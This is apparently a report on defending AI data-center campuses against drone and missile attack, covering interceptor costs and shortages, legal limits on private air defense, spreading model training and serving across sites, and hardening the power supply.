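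Decoys make defenders waste interceptors. Suppose a defender has 80 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting its target, and faces 40 drones. If the attacker adds 40 decoys that the defender cannot tell from real drones, the defender can fire only one interceptor at each object instead of two, and the average number of real drones that get through rises from 1.6 to 8. Russia mixes ballistic missiles with cruise missiles, drones and decoys so that Ukraine has to track many threats and ration its interceptors, according to the Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026).

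A site can run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones. With only 30 interceptors for 40 drones, it would let through 16 on average, because the interceptors would miss six and none would be left for the other ten. If the attacker sent another 40 the next night, before a resupply, all of them would get through. A March 2026 article in Small Wars Journal quotes an expert who expects efficiency to decline rather than collapse suddenly as interceptors run low. That may be true of a country that can move missiles between regions, but a single site with one launcher can go from good protection to none in an evening.

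Ukraine's Patriot batteries often run out of interceptors after the first attacks of the month, according to a Financial Times correspondent quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine regularly uses up its Patriot missiles but receives new shipments*. He said interceptors sometimes arrive in batches of only five to 15. He was qualifying reports that Ukraine had run out altogether, but a building attacked in the third week of the month could still have no Patriot protection.

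### What an interception costs and what it saves

A Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 to produce, and a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to Fortune (2026). A defender who fires one Patriot at one Shahed therefore spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker.

Forty Shaheds cost $0.8 million to $2 million. Firing two PAC-3 MSE missiles at each would cost $312 million, while using two $3,000 interceptor drones against each would cost $240,000. The defender can spend less than the attacker if it has enough interceptor drones. Russia uses jet drones partly to deny defenders this cheaper option.

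The owner of a campus should also compare the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. Suppose a drone that gets through would destroy one $260 million data hall, and each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping it. The first interceptor prevents an average loss of $208 million. The second, which matters only if the first misses, prevents about $42 million, the third about $8 million, and the fourth about $1.7 million. At $3.9 million each, the first three are worth firing, but the fourth is not.

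On that reasoning, even Patriot interceptors are a bargain for an AI company. In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Vogt and Kollars mention a $16 billion data center in Michigan. For the same money, the owner could in theory buy about 4,100 PAC-3 MSEs, roughly five times the number of Patriot interceptors the United States was estimated to have left in July 2026.

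The American Security Project calls for an additional $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion in AI computing. If all $2 billion went to PAC-3 MSE interceptors, it would buy about 510 of them and leave nothing for launchers or radars.

### Competition for scarce interceptors

Money cannot solve the problem quickly, because nobody has enough interceptors to sell. The United States fired 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots in the first 39 days of its war with Iran, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Fox News. The true stock numbers are secret, but CSIS estimated that by late July the country had 759 to 827 Patriots left, about a third of its prewar stock, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452 (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Associated Press similarly estimated that the Patriot stock had fallen by at least 65 percent, though the Pentagon said its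 arsenal was still deep.

Factories will need years to replenish interceptor stocks. Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 PAC-3 MSE interceptors for Patriot in 2025 and hopes to be able to make 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. The US Army has awarded the company a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, according to Army Times (2026). Even so, CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take at least three years to return to prewar levels.

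The countries already waiting have strong claims:

- Ukraine says it needs about 150 Patriot interceptors a month and received an average of 12 a month in 2026. In October the United States approved the sale of 500 more for $2.1 billion, but they may take several years to arrive, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine is running low on missiles for Patriot systems* (2026).
- American forces in Europe have a "beyond critical" shortage, two officials told the Associated Press in a report carried by PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026). The same report describes a "very limited" ability to stop even a single Russian ballistic strike, according to Meduza's *U.S. forces in Europe do not have enough Patriots* (2026).
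- Poland and Switzerland are waiting for missiles from the same production line, as Hindustan Times' *Ukraine out of stock, allies in a queue* reports.

Even within its own country, a private data center would compete for interceptors with cities, air bases and power stations. Vogt and Kollars argue that military planners should treat data centers as key terrain if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses. If the United States divided its entire July stock of Patriot interceptors among 30 campuses, each would get about 26, enough to engage 13 ballistic missiles at two interceptors per missile. None would be left to defend anything else. The country also has only eight THAAD batteries.

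Cheaper interceptors may eventually help. Ukraine and its European partners are developing one called Freyja. Its developer forecasts a price of about $1 million per round, with a goal of $700,000, but the missile first flew only in June 2026. The partners hope to make a first real interception of a ballistic missile by the end of 2027, according to Defense News.

Russia, by contrast, makes its own air defenses but doesn't have enough to cover its roughly 17 million square kilometers. A system with a reach of 15 km protects around 700 square kilometers, so covering the whole country would take some 24,000 systems. Russia has to choose which sites to defend, and its refineries, warehouses and military bases need protection as well as its data centers. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press in the report carried by ABC News that Russia doesn't have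 enough air defense for such a big country.

Guns and interceptor drones are easier to get than Patriot batteries. An owner concerned only about propeller drones can plan a useful point defense with these weapons today, if the law allows it. Protection against ballistic missiles depends on whether the state assigns a battery and keeps it supplied.

### Defense against hypersonic missiles

Some arguments about AI deterrence depend on the assumption that nobody can defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. If that assumption is correct, an owner should spend nothing on such a defense and put the money into copies and distant sites.

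Air defenses can stop even very fast missiles. Patriot can intercept the Zircon, a Russian hypersonic cruise missile, according to a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman quoted by the Associated Press. Many ballistic missiles are as fast. Of the 262 ballistic missiles that the Emirates detected by 10 March, its defenses destroyed 241, while 19 fell into the sea and two struck its territory, according to Aletihad. But ballistic missiles are easier to intercept than hypersonic gliders, because they mostly follow a predictable arc, while gliders can turn.

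Long-range gliders also avoid much of a country's missile defense. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines warheads that fly around the earth on a low path. An early-warning radar can detect such a warhead at an altitude of 120 km from perhaps 1,000 km away, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 km for an ordinary long-range missile. At 7 km per second, this cuts the warning from about 11 minutes to less than two and a half. The interceptors that protect the United States against long-range missiles hit their targets in space. At these lower altitudes, the interceptors fly so fast that the air heats and blinds their infrared sensors. Gliders such as Russia's Avangard fly even lower for most of their route, so they pose the same problem.

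National defenses against ordinary long-range missiles are unreliable too. A missile can release decoys in space, where they are hard to tell from the warhead. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) argues that putting interceptors in orbit would not solve this, and that intercepting a missile early would leave sensors even less time to spot the real warhead.

Interceptors near the campus have an advantage because an intercontinental glider attacking it must eventually come to them. Air slows the glider as it descends, and the crew knows which site to protect. But the glider can keep turning during the last seconds, and there is no public combat record of any defense against one. Nobody outside the armed forces can give a reliable probability of interception.

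The number of missiles matters as much as their speed. Suppose ten arrive together and the defender fires two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, the chance that no missile gets through is 66 percent. At 50 percent, that chance falls to about 6 percent, and an average of 2.5 missiles hit the campus.

The claim is therefore too strong for hypersonic missiles in general, and unproven for the most advanced gliders. It is still a sound planning assumption for nearly every data center, because almost none has a full Patriot-class battery beside it. Even countries that own such batteries may have no interceptors to load. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Ukraine's president, the country shot down only one of 27 ballistic missiles on 1 August. Raufoglu reports in *Ukraine Critically Short Of Air Defenses* that Ukraine stopped none of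 the missiles in a large overnight attack later that month.

### Who may jam or shoot

Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law usually forbids jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission. In the United States, federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime even for the owner of the land beneath it. Communications law also bans private jammers, which can disrupt airliners, telephones and emergency radios, so a company that put one on its data center's roof could be prosecuted. Congress has given counter-drone powers mainly to government agencies.

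Governments at war can change such rules. In late 2025 Ukraine began a trial that lets companies running critical infrastructure form air-defense groups under air force control. Without that control, a private crew may hit a friendly aircraft or waste ammunition on a drone that another unit has already engaged. A company that wants its own guns should settle who gives the order to fire before it buys them, because a Geran-3 leaves only minutes to decide.

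Military air defense also raises the question of whether a data center is a lawful target under the laws of war. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a broadly similar definition.

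An air defense battery is a military objective, and an enemy may lawfully attack it even if the attack also damages the data center it protects, unless the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The battery's protection does not by itself make the data center a military objective. Placing launchers a few kilometers away reduces the risk of incidental damage and gives them a better chance of hitting drones before they reach the data center.

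The treaty makes an exception for dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, but not for data centers. It permits weapons whose only purpose is to defend those sites, and forbids attacks on the weapons as long as they do nothing else.

A data center's legal status depends more on what it is used for than on who defends it. A data center that processes intelligence for an army can be a military objective even if it has no weapons on site. Russia alleges that the Ukrainian data centers it has struck were used this way. Iran went further and declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute, but such a declaration does not determine the legal status of any particular building. A company can make the civilian status of its other data centers clearer by keeping military work in separate facilities, although an enemy may ignore the difference.

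Private guards who shoot at an enemy's drones risk losing their protection from attack, because civilians lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities. Non-binding guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross does not count defending oneself or others against an unlawful attack as direct participation. But an attack on a data center that also serves the armed forces may be lawful, so this exception is little help to its guards, and soldiers are the safer choice for defending it.

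## Spreading computing over several sites

An owner can disperse three things: stored data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the serving of models to users, and the training of a single model. Stored data and weights only need a copy at another site. Serving also needs spare computers at the other sites. Training is the hardest to spread because processors at every site work on the same model and must keep their copies of its weights synchronized.

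### Copies of data and weights

To resume training after a strike, an owner needs a copy of the model's weights and of the two running figures that the training software keeps for each weight to determine how far to change it next. At two bytes per number, this data takes up about six terabytes for a model with one trillion parameters, and a 10-gigabit link can send it in 80 minutes. If the owner starts sending a new copy every two hours, the owner loses at most 3 hours and 20 minutes of training in a strike, or about $1 million of computing time on the hypothetical 500 MW campus.

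Customer records change constantly, so the owner has to choose between a distant second copy and a complete one. If the software waits until both sites have saved each change, the second copy is always complete, but every change takes longer. A signal's round trip through fiber takes about 1 millisecond between sites 100 km apart and 20 milliseconds between sites 2,000 km apart. If the software doesn't wait, the second site can be on another continent, but a strike on the first destroys the last few seconds or minutes of changes.

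Storing the weights at more sites also gives spies more places to steal them. Encryption protects a stored copy if the owner keeps the key elsewhere, but a site that runs the model needs the key.

### Copies abroad and data-localization laws

Data-localization laws require certain data, often personal, financial or government records, to stay in the country. An owner in a large country may be able to obey such a law and still keep a copy out of the enemy's range, but a drone that flies 1,000 km can reach every legal location in a small country.

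RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues in its commentary *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that the strikes on Amazon weaken the argument that data is safest in its home country. Amazon advised customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict. RUSI also points to Ukraine, which expanded its online public services under Russian attack, and to Estonia's "data embassy", a data center in Luxembourg where it keeps copies of state records under its own jurisdiction.

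Moving data in an emergency can expose a company to legal action. In TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, Kevin Miller, a technology executive at the software company IFS, called for laws to protect organizations that move data out of a damaged data center. He also said that cloud customers sometimes don't know where their data is. Most states lack a detailed picture of which critical services depend on which data centers, according to RUSI.

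Governments that want copies of their data abroad to survive a first strike have to permit them in peacetime, because a legal exception that begins only when war does may come after the data has been destroyed. They also need a country willing to host their critical systems. A foreign site owned by the same company may still be a target, since Iran has threatened American technology companies by name.

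### Serving models and the reserve rule

Serving an AI model is easy to divide among sites because each can answer requests without communicating with the others. A modern AI rack has more than 14 terabytes of shared memory, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), so the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model fit in a single rack. Distance matters little to users because the round trip to a site 5,000 km away takes about 50 milliseconds in fiber, while a chatbot may take several seconds to write its answer.

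After a strike, the surviving sites have to take over the lost site's requests. Suppose an owner has N equal sites and wants full service after losing k of them. The remaining N − k sites must carry the whole load, so each needs a capacity of 1/(N − k) of the load. The capacity of all N sites together is therefore

total capacity = need × N / (N − k)

The table gives the total as a multiple of the need.

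| Number of sites | One lost | Two lost | Three lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.18 |

A service that needs 500 MW of IT load can survive the loss of one of six equal sites if they total 600 MW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra 100 MW costs $3.8 billion. Yandex lost all or part of three sites within four days. To cover three losses, the six sites would need to total 1,000 MW, and the extra 500 MW would cost $19 billion.

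In normal times, the reserve can do research, train models or process other non-urgent jobs, and the owner can stop this work when a site is lost. If only half of the computing at six sites is urgent, the owner can lose three sites and still do all of the urgent work. The rule then limits how much urgent work the owner accepts, and the owner may not have to buy extra machines.

If the sites differ in size, the owner should assume that the attacker will pick the largest ones. A network with one 400 MW campus and five 40 MW sites would lose two-thirds of its capacity if it lost the campus.

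### How several sites train one model

The usual way to divide training between distant sites is data parallelism, which *Agora* (2026) describes along with other methods. Each step works as follows:

1. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of training data.
2. Its processors calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the model to reduce its errors.
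3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average, so that all the copies stay identical when the next step begins.

A full transfer of a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 16 terabits and takes 1.6 seconds on a link that carries 10 terabits per second. If the processors calculate for five seconds and then wait for the transfer, they are idle 24 percent of the time. On an ordinary 10-gigabit connection, the transfer takes 27 minutes, and a large training run may need more than a million steps.

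Other methods divide the model itself. NVIDIA advises against splitting a model's individual calculations across distant sites, because the processors have to exchange results too often. Pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds different layers of the model, is better suited to long links, and *GeoPipe* (2025) tested a version of it on 64 Huawei processors in three data centers. But losing any one site removes part of the model, so data parallelism, which keeps a full copy at every site, is the better choice for an owner who expects attacks.

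Companies with their own fiber can exchange gradients between sites at every training step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, so neighboring sites would need links of 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, compared with roughly five seconds of computation. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI spread the run over many sites to find enough electricity and did not consider protection from attack.

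Companies already train AI models this way. Google trained its first Gemini model synchronously across several sites, according to *Multicluster training*. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked large data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites" that supports one training job.

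### Exchanging updates less often

Sites with slower links can train separately for many steps and then combine what they have learned. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. All sites start from the same weights and train on different data. After a set number of steps, they calculate the average change:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

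M is the number of sites, θ_start stands for the weights they began with, and θ_m stands for the weights that site m has reached. A second optimizer (a rule for adjusting weights) uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues from the result.

The next table shows the average traffic for the trillion-parameter model between two sites if each step takes five seconds.

| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Traffic at 16 bits per parameter | Traffic at 4 bits per parameter |
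|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 3,200 Gbps | 800 Gbps |
| 24 | 2 minutes | 133 Gbps | 33 Gbps |
| 100 | 8 minutes | 32 Gbps | 8 Gbps |
| 500 | 42 minutes | 6.4 Gbps | 1.6 Gbps |

Each link carries more traffic when a ring has more than two sites. With eight sites, it carries 1.75 times as much as with two. These averages also assume that the sites spread the transfer over the whole interval. If they send everything at the end and wait for it to arrive, they need a faster link or lose training time.

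If the copies exchange updates too rarely, they diverge and the combined model gets worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original DiLoCo tests found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a much larger loss in a small experiment with eight workers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.65 with an exchange every 100 steps to 22.67 at 500 and 28.17 at 1,000. In the best recent large tests, the copies exchange updates every 24 to 30 steps.

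### What the newest methods have achieved

The strongest results on model quality come from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper. The method divides the model into 24 fragments and sends them in turn, one per step, while training continues. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), a summary for Google DeepMind, gives an average benchmark score of 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for conventional training. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed links of 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

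Douillard and colleagues compared models with two, five and nine billion parameters and found similar scores at each size. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model at real sites across the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as in one data center, and conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The researchers call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large conventional run would have reserved faster links.

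The largest model in these tests has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet connections, earning rewards for the computing power they contributed. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, sent only the largest changes and compressed the data more than 146-fold. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of calculation and 70 seconds of communication, so the processors were working about 94.5 percent of the time.

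Lidin and colleagues report that their model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's conventionally trained LLaMA-2-70B. Their model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6 against 84.3. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The project also used little computing power. Each round had up to 20 participants, so if each had the required minimum of eight processors, there were up to 160 in total, a little more than in two modern AI racks.

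Smaller experiments that compare the methods more directly still find a cost:

- *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports a validation loss (the model's error on text it hasn't seen) of 2.723 for conventional training and 2.802 for DiLoCo. A new schedule with 27 percent fewer exchanges than DiLoCo reached 2.784, which closes less than a quarter of the gap.
- *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small model on three supercomputers and reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for centralized training.
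- *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that quality falls as the number of workers grows. The paper's improved method reduced the loss by 0.9 percent with one worker and 5.8 percent with 128.

By Epoch AI's reading, earlier work found that training at eight sites instead of one loses the equivalent of about a third of the training compute. Google's near-equal scores suggest that frequent exchanges and long training can remove most of that loss. In Google's two-billion-parameter test, the new method scored slightly worse on text than conventional training after 26 billion tokens and slightly better after 1.3 trillion. But Google was testing its own method. Its 12-billion-parameter model is also about 80 times smaller than the trillion-parameter example, and nobody has shown publicly that the quality holds at the larger size.

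Some training work can be spread across sites almost as easily as serving. In reinforcement learning, many computers generate attempts at a task, and the training software rewards the good ones. Epoch AI describes one such run, INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 nodes. The computers that generate attempts can use a version of the model that is a few steps old, so they don't have to wait for every update, and losing some of them does little harm. The machines that update the weights still need protection.

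### Losing a site during training

Spreading a conventional training run over more sites can make it easier to interrupt. If each of four sites independently has a 10 percent chance of being knocked out during the run, the chance of losing at least one is 34 percent, and losing one stops training at all four. If the software and the network can work without the missing site, the owner can restart from the last saved copy on the other three, losing a quarter of its computing instead of all of it.

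With Google's method, the other sites keep training when one fails. A central program called the syncer collects fragments from whichever sites respond, combines them and sends back the result, giving any missing site a weight of zero. Douillard reports that training continued when whole groups of processors went offline, and that they rejoined when they came back.

In the accompanying simulations, each of 1.2 million chips failed about once a year. Training split across eight separate groups of chips did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that could drop failed machines. The simulated failures were scattered and then repaired, while a missile can disable a site for months. The experiment on three supercomputers is a closer test of sites leaving a run. Sites left four times, and the software reassigned their unfinished data without losing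 any or using it twice.

For training, the reserve rule gives the delay caused by losing sites. If a run uses eight equal sites and loses one, the remaining work takes 8/7 as long, or 14 percent longer. If it loses four, the remaining work takes twice as long. An owner who can accept a late model needs no spare capacity for training, but one racing a rival may be unwilling to wait.

The syncer in Google's design runs on ordinary processors that the researchers assume to be very reliable, so an owner who expects strikes should keep a standby at another site. A site that rejoins has to copy the weights and running figures from a healthy one within 24 steps. For the trillion-parameter model, that means copying 48 terabits in two minutes, or 400 gigabits per second, three times the regular traffic.

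### What distant sites still share

Two sites 1,000 km apart may depend on the same fiber route. Tae Oh, the founder of a satellite-network company, told TechTarget that backup regions often rely on the same ground networks and gateways. His company sells an alternative, but owners can check his claim by asking their carriers for maps of the cable paths. A ring of sites stays connected after one cut, but two cuts can split it. Undersea cables are also exposed. In October 2026, Iran's security chief threatened data centers and the cables connected to them if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

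Sites on one electricity grid can lose power together, as happened across Spain and Portugal in the 2025 blackout. Separate sites may also need the same spare parts. If an attack destroys transformers at three sites, the owner may have to wait for one manufacturer to replace them all. If the sites run identical software, an error or a cyberattack at one can spread to the rest.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. A network of sites needs more permits, more skilled workers in different places and more complicated software. A single campus also gives the owner more flexibility, since a future training method might require constant communication that only short cables can carry.

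### A few large campuses or many small ones

Dispersion forces an attacker to divide its weapons and the defender to divide its air defenses. Suppose an owner has 1 GW of IT load, either in two campuses of 500 MW or in twenty sites of 50 MW. An attacker has 60 drones, and five hits on the shared power or cooling equipment shut down a site of either size. Each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a drone, and the owner divides its interceptors equally among the sites. The table shows how much computing the attacker can expect to shut down.

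| Interceptors in total | Two campuses | Twenty sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| 120 | 50% | 30% |
| 240 | Usually 0% | 20% |

With 120 interceptors, each large campus has 60. If the attacker sends all its drones at one campus, the defenders can fire only once at each drone, and an average of 12 get through. If the computing is spread over small sites instead, each site has six interceptors, so about ten drones can stop it, and the attacker has enough drones to stop six.

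With 240 interceptors, the result reverses. The defenders of a large campus can fire twice at each of the 60 drones, and an average of 2.4 get through. The chance that at least five do is about 9 percent. At a small site, 12 interceptors cannot stop 15 drones, so the attacker can still disable four sites. Dispersion is therefore most useful to an owner with little air defense. The calculation leaves out the extra radars and crews that many small sites need.

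The result depends heavily on the assumption that five hits stop a site of any size. If each large campus has ten independent power and cooling systems, and each system takes five hits to stop, an attacker needs 50 hits to stop the whole campus. Without air defense, 60 drones could then stop 60% of the two campuses' capacity, the same share as at twenty small sites. An owner can get some of the benefit of dispersion by separating the systems within one campus, although a heavy missile or the loss of the main grid connection may still affect all of them.

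Distance from the attacker can matter more than the number of sites. If ten of the twenty sites are out of the drones' range, the owner keeps half of its computing no matter how many drones the attacker builds.

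## Protecting the power supply

A data center stops when its servers lose power, whether the break is at a distant power plant or in a switchgear cabinet beside the data hall. The owner has to choose which parts of the supply path to shield, which to duplicate and which to stock as spares.

### From the grid to the server

The table follows the electricity supply of the hypothetical 500 MW campus. The repair time for lines comes from an energy official quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine's energy grid this winter*. The times for large transformers and switchgear are the market figures given earlier, and the other times are rough estimates for new equipment.

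| Step | What a hit interrupts | Repair or replacement | Usual redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants on the grid | Often nothing, if other plants have capacity to spare | Months to years | Other plants |
| High-voltage lines | Grid supply, if the campus has only one route | About a day | Two routes at many large sites |
| Large transformers | About 80 MW each, or everything if fire spreads | Two to four years | One spare |
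| Substation controls | Possibly the whole substation | Weeks to months | Duplicate relays, often in the same building |
| Switchgear | One or more buildings | About 44 weeks | Two sets |
| Diesel generators | Backup for one building | One to two years | One or more spares |
| Small transformers | One data hall | Several months to more than a year | Two paths |
| Batteries | Power until the generators start | Months | One spare set or two paths |
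| Rack power supplies | A few servers | Days, from stock | Spare units in each rack |

The grid can replace a lost power plant only if it has capacity to spare. In December 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, Pennsylvania and neighboring states, secured about 6.6 GW less supply for 2027 and 2028 than it needs to maintain its reserve for reliability, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

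Spare generation is also useless if the grid can't deliver it. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's energy committee, said in Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) that Russia now attacks substations because Ukraine can still generate enough electricity. The think tank DiXi Group forecasts a shortfall of up to 2.57 GW this winter even without major new losses of power plants. That forecast leaves out the limits caused by damaged substations, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*, so shortages may be worse in some cities.

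### Why backup equipment can fail together

Engineers use N for the number of units a site needs. A site with N+1 redundancy has one extra unit, as the hypothetical campus does with nine transformers for a load that needs eight. With 2N redundancy, the campus would have two sets of eight transformers, each able to carry the whole load. Full fault tolerance requires 2N or 2N+1 for the entire system, including cooling and AI hardware, according to the American Security Project. That would roughly double the campus's $19 billion cost, so an owner is more likely to duplicate only the power path.

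Suppose each of two paths is out of service 1 percent of the time. If their faults are independent, both are out together 0.01 percent of the time, or less than an hour a year. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with a factor β, the share of one path's failures that also disable the other:

P(both out) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here q is the chance that one path is out. If β is 10 percent, both paths are out 0.108 percent of the time, about eleven times as often as if they failed independently. If both run through the same yard and the main danger is an explosion there, β might be 90 percent. Both paths are then out 0.9 percent of the time, hardly better than the 1 percent for a single path.

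The owner can lower β by building two substations on opposite sides of the campus, with cables in separate trenches. The two supply lines should come from different grid substations, because lines that meet a few kilometers away can fail together. Each path needs its own controls and its own emergency switch. Otherwise, firefighters may have to shut off both paths. At Amazon's building in the UAE, they shut off the generators along with the main supply.

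### How much diesel a campus burns

A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the daily fuel need is

liters per day = load in kilowatts × 24 × 0.27

Generators supplying 1 GW burn about 6.5 million liters of fuel a day. A site with an IT load of 1 GW draws about 1.3 GW in total, so its generators would burn 8.4 million liters a day. The next table assumes 30,000-liter trucks and a store of 8.4 million liters, enough to run the hypothetical campus at full load for 48 hours.

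| Total load | Liters per day | Truckloads per day | How long the store lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 6.5 million | 216 | 1.3 days |
| 650 MW (whole campus) | 4.2 million | 140 | 2 days |
| 100 MW | 650,000 | 22 | 13 days |
| 10 MW | 65,000 | 2 | 130 days |

At full load, the campus needs a truckload of fuel about every ten minutes, while the war may be damaging roads and refineries. Money is less of an obstacle, because at a dollar per liter the fuel costs about $4.2 million a day, less than the $7 million a day the owner loses when its computing equipment sits idle.

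Generator ratings also limit how long a site can run without the grid. ISO 8528, the international standard for these ratings, allows a generator rated for emergency standby to run about 200 hours a year, at an average of no more than 70 percent of its rated power. That is a little over eight days, far less than the wait for a new transformer. Owners who expect longer outages have to buy generators rated for continuous use, which deliver less power for their size and price.

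### What backup power can save

Batteries alone can usually save a training run. Resuming training of a trillion-parameter model requires six terabytes of saved data. Storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second can record that in one minute, and the batteries last five to ten minutes. The cooling pumps should keep running while the servers shut down, so that the chips don't overheat. One small generator can then power the storage and network equipment for the 80 minutes it takes to send the saved data to another site.

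Backup power can also keep a small priority service running for months. Ten megawatts can power and cool about 75 AI racks with some 5,400 processors. The owner could use them to run dozens of copies of a trillion-parameter model for hospitals, the government or its most important customers. Five 3 MW generators can supply this power at about two-thirds of their rating. If the campus has 200 generators and runs them in groups of five, each for its permitted 200 hours, it can keep the service running for about eleven months.

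This works only if the owner has already installed cables from all the generators to the priority racks and a small cooling system for those racks. Ukrinform's *Енергетика під ударами* (2026) makes a similar point about Ukrainian hospitals and boiler houses, where a generator is no help without fuel, maintenance and a proper connection.

Diesel can't keep the whole campus training for long.

### Gas turbines, batteries, fuel cells and small reactors

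A power plant on the campus removes the need for long power lines. Many gas turbines generate at a voltage that the site's switchgear can use directly or after one small voltage change, so their electricity doesn't have to pass through the large grid transformers. But each type of plant still has a supply line or exposed equipment that an attacker could target.

| Source | What it depends on | What stays exposed | What it does best |
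|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | A gas pipeline, or diesel in tanks | Air intakes, exhausts, gas station at the fence | Full supply for long periods |
| Fuel cells | A gas pipeline | Hundreds or thousands of outdoor cabinets | Full supply from many small units |
| Batteries | Another source to recharge them | Outdoor containers that can burn | Minutes to a few hours |
| Small reactors | New fuel every few years | Turbine hall, cooling, transformers | Full supply without fuel deliveries |

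Turbines that are 40 percent efficient would burn about 3.9 million cubic meters of gas a day to supply 650 MW. A campus can hardly store that much, so it depends on the pipeline. The pipe is underground, but the compressor stations that push the gas along are on the surface, and some run on grid electricity. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts stopped gas wells and processing plants, which left power stations short of fuel. Some turbines can switch to diesel, but they would need about as many fuel trucks as diesel generators do.

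Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. A 650 MW plant would need about 2,000 units of 325 kW each. A warhead that destroyed twenty of them would remove only 1 percent of the power, but a break in the gas pipeline would stop them all.

Running the campus on batteries for four hours takes 2.6 gigawatt-hours, or about 520 containers of 5 megawatt-hours each. A full day takes more than 3,000 containers. Batteries can bridge short interruptions and supply power while generators start, but they aren't useful for replacing a fuel supply. Gaps between the containers keep one burning battery from igniting the next.

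A small reactor carries fuel for years, though none is publicly known to power an AI campus yet. Small reactors may share a weakness with Ukraine's large ones, which depend on substations that can be attacked. One attack on substations in February 2026 halved the output of the country's nuclear plants, and a larger one could force them to shut down, according to the Kyiv Independent. On 3 November Russia sent three drones at a substation that the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant needs for stable operation (Culverwell 2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*). A reactor next to a campus could avoid long transmission lines, but its owner would still have to protect the transformers and cooling. Damage to the reactor could also contaminate the campus.

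### Ukraine's concrete shelters

Ukraine has the longest recent experience of protecting substations against drones and missiles. After Russia's first large attacks on the grid in late 2022, the government ordered standard designs for protective structures. Their main purpose is to save autotransformers, the very large transformers that connect two high-voltage networks. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* draws on a parliamentary inquiry, the state audit office and the builders themselves. That 2025 article, from the Ukrainian outlet Business Censor, describes three levels:

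- Level I consists of sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with sand or stone) that stop fragments.
- Level II is a reinforced concrete structure around the autotransformer that can withstand attack drones.
- Level III is a much larger permanent structure, meant to survive direct hits by individual missiles.

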